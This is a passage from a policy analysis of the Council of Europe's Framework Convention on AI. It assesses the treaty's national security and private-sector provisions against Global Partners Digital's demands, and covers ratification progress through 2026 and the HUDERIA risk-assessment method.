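Ævarsdóttir and the two lawyers from the International Commission of Jurists all called Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. They have a good case, because a government does not have to show that setting the Convention aside is necessary in a particular situation. GPD thought the outcome "undoubtedly better" than sweeping national security exemptions, but this is hard to defend because the final text has no necessity test, which one option in the December 2023 draft included.

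Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin objected that this prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights. The Explanatory Report partly addresses this objection by stating that once a system becomes available, it should in principle comply with the Convention, including in how its makers designed and developed it. GPD's assessment did not discuss the research exclusion. It did not mention the defence exclusion either, although GPD had asked CAI a year earlier to delete or replace that exclusion.

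### Risk, bans, remedies and follow-up

Article 16 requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI. These measures should reflect how severe and likely the harm is, and continue throughout a system's life. A Party can set risk categories in law, leave assessments to the organisations that build and use AI, or do both. The Convention itself does not contain risk categories.

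It contains no red lines either. Article 16(4) requires a Party to "assess the need" for a moratorium, ban or other measure where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Party decides whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. This is weaker than the revised zero draft of January 2023, which would at least have required states to make bans legally possible.

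Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only "to the extent remedies are required" by a Party's international obligations and in line with its legal system. It also requires Parties to have measures to ensure that relevant information about an AI system is documented and that affected people can use that information to challenge a decision.

A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states and any other members bound by the treaty, will monitor how the treaty works. It can identify problems, recommend interpretations and hold public hearings, but its recommendations are not binding and it has no fixed timetable. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and companies. Each Party also needs a domestic oversight body that acts independently,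 though the Explanatory Report allows this body to be part of a government department.

### GPD's verdict

Global Partners Digital welcomed the treaty as a needed effort to agree international standards. It expected the rules on transparency and accountability to make AI decisions easier to understand and to trace, which would in turn help people obtain remedies. It then named four shortcomings:

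- States can choose not to apply specific provisions directly to private companies.
- There are exemptions for national security.
- The treaty has no red lines and no unambiguous criteria for assessing risk. GPD expected this to lead to uneven protection: EU countries would have to ban social scoring under the AI Act, for example, while other Parties might allow it.
- Labour, health and the environment have no provisions of their own.

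The fourth point was more specific to GPD's work with partners outside Europe and North America. GPD was concerned about the working conditions of people who help design and develop AI systems, and it thought the omission of this issue suggested that the treaty might neglect the priorities of countries outside the Global North. The December 2023 draft had included an article on preserving health, with the environment in square brackets. In the final text, health, the environment and labour appear together only in the preamble, as wider risks that states should consider. Article 19 adds environmental and social implications to the matters for public consultation. Neither passage deals with the conditions of AI workers.

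GPD also had "ongoing concerns around the inclusion of stakeholders", though it did not elaborate. It had already objected to the closed drafting group in January 2023, when, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it signed a protest statement. By contrast, the Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, credited the text's regulatory balance to input from governments, experts, industry and civil society, in a statement reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024). Observers had been able to comment in writing and speak at plenaries. But Ævarsdóttir's account of the last days supports GPD, because the compromise on companies arrived too late for outsiders to influence it.

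The table compares the final text with GPD's main demands, including those it made jointly with other organisations.

| Demand | Made by GPD | Final provision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage of public and private sectors | Jointly | Article 3(1): full duties for public authorities, a choice for other private actors | Partly met |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Jointly | Article 3(2): no duty to apply the treaty | Not met |
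| No explicit exclusion of defence | Alone and jointly | Article 3(4): defence excluded | Not met |
| Clear criteria for banning unacceptable systems | Jointly | Article 16(4): each Party decides | Not met |
| Mandatory impact assessments with public results | Jointly | Article 16: risk management required, publication optional | Partly met |
| Established rights stated as rights | Jointly | Chapter III: "principles" | Not met |
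| Independent oversight | Alone and jointly | Articles 23 and 26: national bodies, and a conference of the Parties themselves | Partly met |
| Definitions compatible with other instruments | Alone | Article 2: the OECD's definition of an AI system | Met |
| No reservations, or only limited ones | Alone | Article 34: one reservation, for federal states | Met |
| Separate provisions on labour, health and the environment | Jointly | Preamble and Article 19 only | Not met |

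GPD made both of the fully met demands in its own analysis of April 2023. That is weak evidence that GPD caused them to be met, because CAHAI had already recommended compatible definitions and the draft GPD reviewed already ruled out reservations.

GPD's optimism depended largely on what would happen next. It wanted civil society to press governments to apply the treaty directly to companies, to help make national oversight bodies independent, and to contribute to the Conference of the Parties. It pointed out that a similar body under the Budapest Convention had helped make cybercrime laws more respectful of rights. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger AI treaty, also thought the Conference could make up for some of the text's weaknesses. But the Conference cannot compel a Party to change its approach to companies, so any change would depend largely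 on pressure from other governments and the public.

### How others judged the text

Several official bodies shared GPD's concerns. Ævarsdóttir's report quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, as criticising the lack of red lines and the "largely declarative" nature of the provisions. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected to the weaker rules for companies, the national security exemption and the lack of clear criteria for bans.

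The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gave its opinion on 18 April 2024. According to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, the vote was 66 to none. The Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, calling this "a significant loophole". It urged all Council of Europe members to apply the treaty fully to companies.

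The Assembly did not propose changing the clause on companies, because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise. She had preferred full coverage but would have accepted a conditional opt-out, which would have made full coverage the default. The Assembly did propose other amendments:

- Parties could restrict the treaty for national security or defence only where the activities were necessary to protect those interests.
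- Parties would have to create mechanisms for banning or limiting AI uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- New articles would protect health, the environment and whistleblowers.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May without these changes.

In its announcement that day, the Council of Europe defended the two routes for companies as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. That is a good reason to let states choose their own methods, but a less convincing one for letting them choose between specific duties and a general aim, because the Convention already allows each Party to carry out its duties through its own legal system. The reason was more likely political. According to Ævarsdóttir's report, some negotiating states were not ready to accept equal coverage of public and private bodies.

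ECNL, speaking for CINGO, was much harsher than GPD. In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (6 June 2024), ECNL compared the treaty to an empty eggshell. It criticised the national security exemption, the lack of a principle on health and the environment, and vague wording such as "seek to ensure". It also complained that governments had ignored calls to avoid double standards for the public and private sectors.

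GPD and ECNL largely agreed about the text's flaws. Part of the difference in tone may come from timing, since GPD wrote while amendments were still possible and ECNL wrote after the ministers had left them out. They also used different standards. GPD compared the result with a treaty that left companies out, and its relative optimism on that point was reasonable because every Party has to do something about private AI and report on it. ECNL compared the treaty with existing human rights law. Even so, it planned to monitor how governments signed, ratified and carried out the Convention, and to press for a larger role for civil society in that work.

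## Signature, ratification and guidance since adoption (May 2024 to December 2026)

The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed that day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Uruguay in September 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, 15 of them Council of Europe members.

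A signature mainly expresses an intention to join. The treaty binds a state only after that state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, as the Law Gazette reported when the first governments signed.

So far only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU completed ratification on 15 May at a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

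The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. The treaty still needs four more ratifications, including those three. The EU acted on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed. One candidate is Switzerland, whose path to ratification was among the subjects of a September conference in Zurich, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The same announcement calls the EU the first Party, but the treaty does not yet bind the EU. The Dutch record still showed a single ratification in late October, and there is a three-month waiting period, so the Convention cannot have entered into force by early December 2026.

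Hoxtell (2025) calls American ratification "highly unlikely" under the Trump administration in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank. If Hoxtell is right, governments gave up full coverage of companies to get an American signature that commits the United States to very little. The same concession also helped to bring in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

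### Declarations on private companies

GPD's main objection in 2024 was to the choice that states have over private companies. They can declare their choice either when they sign or when they ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database contains three such declarations:

- Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's specific duties, to private actors.
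- Ukraine declared when it signed in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures". It did not describe them.
- The EU declared when it ratified in May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI through its AI Act.

Norway and the EU have therefore chosen the route that GPD wanted, but the EU's choice will probably change little for companies, because the AI Act would have regulated them even without the treaty. According to Hoxtell, EU negotiators believed that compliance with the Act would satisfy the Convention, and this belief guided their whole position in the talks.

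The EU's declaration is also limited to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems "in the European Union". A system that a European company builds and sells only in Africa or Latin America seems to fall outside it. GPD had joined the process partly to represent partner organisations in those regions, and the declaration would not directly protect those organisations' members in such a case.

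Ukraine's declaration is closer to what GPD feared. Once the treaty binds both countries, a rejected job applicant in Norway could expect information and a way to complain, but the Convention would not require either in Ukraine.

The governments most relevant to GPD's objection are the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had resisted binding duties on companies. All five have signed the treaty, but the Dutch record contains no declaration from any of them. They insisted on having a choice, and they can wait until they ratify to make it. GPD's main concern has therefore not yet been tested, because they have not chosen and no state is applying the treaty.

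In October 2024 a peer asked in the House of Lords how the treaty would affect firms that supply facial recognition software to the Home Office and the police. Lord Vallance, the UK science minister, replied that it covered the public sector and the public sector's use of private firms. For other companies there was "an obligation to consider how private sector activities can be taken into account", according to the debate record on the website Parallel Parliament (2024). This understates the duty, because Article 3 requires a Party to address the risks from private AI, not only to consider them. Vallance also treated the government's planned AI bill as separate, and said it would apply only to the few companies at the forefront of AI.

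By June 2026 the government still had no date for ratification. A peer noted in the Lords that the government had promised to enhance "existing laws and measures" once the UK ratified, and asked when that would be. The minister answered that states have "broad discretion" over how to carry out the Convention, which can include leaving existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, the government likewise promises a "proportionate, innovation-friendly" approach that relies on the Human Rights Act and sector regulators.

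This suggests that the UK plans few new duties for companies. It does not commit the UK to either route, because a state can rely partly on existing law under both.

### New evidence on the exemptions and on civil society's influence

Hoxtell assessed the treaty's durability and likely effectiveness, and how democratic the process was. The study draws on documents and seven interviews from July and August 2025. The interviewees were two members of CAI's bureau, a government negotiator, a European Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. The study does not name GPD.

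Hoxtell concluded that the treaty's treatment of companies and its national security exemption would probably limit its effectiveness, because they leave gaps where AI most affects people's rights. This supports GPD's assessment, but Hoxtell sometimes overstates the problem by describing private-sector uses as excluded from the treaty.

It also reports that companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but that their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. American companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them, and European ones expected to be subject to the AI Act anyway. They therefore saw little to contest, which is consistent with GPD's concern that the treaty would place few demands on business.

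The study also gives a different account of who wanted the national security exemption. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they did not give the Commission a mandate to include it in the treaty. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security. They argued that governments with poor human rights records should not be able to join without accepting limits on their security services' use of AI, and that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds either. The United States eventually accepted the exemption.

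Civil society therefore had a powerful ally on each of the two main questions, the EU on companies and the United States on national security, but each ally conceded the point on which it agreed with civil society. GPD's published analyses did not mention this split between the two allies. GPD had presented the talks mostly as a question of whether Europe would move fast enough and whether others would join.

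Hoxtell credited civil society organisations with three gains:

1. Article 16 requires Parties to provide for assessments of AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
2. The Explanatory Report contains language on environmental impact assessments, which the EU also supported.
3. The national security clause states that exempt activities are to respect international law and democratic processes.

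The first gain is doubtful because impact assessments were already in CAHAI's report and the zero draft. Civil society may at most have helped to keep them in. The evidence for all three gains comes largely from the single civil society interviewee, who had a reason to see the campaign as productive. But the government negotiator confirmed that the organisations' arguments had affected governments' positions and the wording, especially in the Explanatory Report. This is reasonable evidence that civil society as a whole had some influence, but it cannot show what GPD contributed.

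GPD had offered to bring in the views of partners outside Europe. Documents from the closed drafting group were confidential, however, and the private sector interviewee said this made it hard for observers to consult their members. Once drafting moved to that group, GPD would have had little time to ask its partners about new wording and limited freedom to show it to them.

### HUDERIA and the problem of uneven risk assessment

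The Council's main response to uneven risk assessment, a problem GPD had also raised, is the non-binding HUDERIA method. It developed the method with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. CAI published HUDERIA in November 2024, and the Council approved it in February 2025. In February 2026, the Council approved a more detailed model for COBRA, the method's first step. Governments and companies can use HUDERIA even in countries that have not signed the Convention.

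Suppose a city wants an AI system to select benefit claims for fraud checks. It would go through five steps:

1. In the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), the city sets out what the system is for, how its makers built it and where staff would use it. It identifies which rights the system could affect and asks whether AI is a suitable tool for the job at all. The result determines how thorough the rest of the assessment needs to be.
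2. For stakeholder engagement, the city works out who could be harmed, such as disabled claimants or recent migrants, and consults them or groups that represent them. They may know of problems that officials have missed.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, the city estimates how serious each harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. Wrongly stopping a family's income could count as a grave risk even if it happened rarely.
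4. The mitigation plan sets out how the city will prevent or reduce these harms and provide remedies for those that still occur. For example, a caseworker might have to review every claim that the system selects.
5. The city reviews the assessment over time, because new data, a software update or a new use could change the risks.

HUDERIA partly addresses GPD's concern. If two governments ask the same questions in the same order, outsiders can more easily compare their answers and see where they disagree. The COBRA model may be especially useful, because a system that looks harmless at the first step may never get a full assessment.

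HUDERIA does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so two cities could follow every step, agree on the likely harms and still make opposite decisions about using the system. A shared method would not prevent the split over social scoring that GPD had predicted, and governments are free not to use the method. HUDERIA also cannot compel publication of the results, which GPD and its allies had demanded in 2023. Hoxtell thought HUDERIA would make national practice more consistent, but that its flexibility could still lead countries to apply the treaty differently.

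The method seems to have attracted some interest. Council members and observer states have piloted it, and a training event in June 2025, the HUDERIA Academy, drew about 100 participants from 30 countries, including some from small and medium-sized companies. Hoxtell was unsure whether the Council would find money to continue this work. Attendance is weak evidence that the method has an effect. A better test would be whether an assessment led a public body to change or abandon a system.

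### The Conference of the Parties and GPD's later role

GPD had placed much of its hope in the Conference of the Parties, which cannot meet until the Convention enters into force. The first states to join will write the Conference's rules. The requirement for national oversight bodies also does not apply yet.

GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief that first appeared in December 2025 and that the institute posted in March 2026, made four recommendations to the EU:

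- ratify the Convention quickly and bring the work of EU institutions into line with it;
- press for a Conference that has formal channels for civil society, publishes governments' compliance reports and reviews how they carry out the treaty;
- pay for training and diplomacy to attract countries outside Europe, especially in the Global South;
- promote the treaty's principles in the EU's other digital agreements and at the United Nations.

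The EU has followed the first recommendation as far as ratification, though the Commission had already proposed this in June 2025. The second is close to what GPD wanted, but the brief acknowledges that strict reporting and public scrutiny could discourage other states from joining. That risk may matter while the treaty still needs four more ratifications. The EU has a strong position because it will be among the first Parties.

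CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Under the plans Hoxtell described, a standing committee would take over its work on AI and human rights, and existing CAI observers would keep their status. GPD could then continue to take part without a new application, although governments had not decided how large a role observers would have.

GPD seems to have said little in public about the Convention since April 2024. ECNL has been more visible. It urged the British government to speed up ratification in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on human rights and AI, which it summarised in *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025). GPD, which is based in Britain, had called for this kind of national pressure. GPD may have raised the treaty with officials privately, as organisations that advise governments often do, but there is no public record of this.
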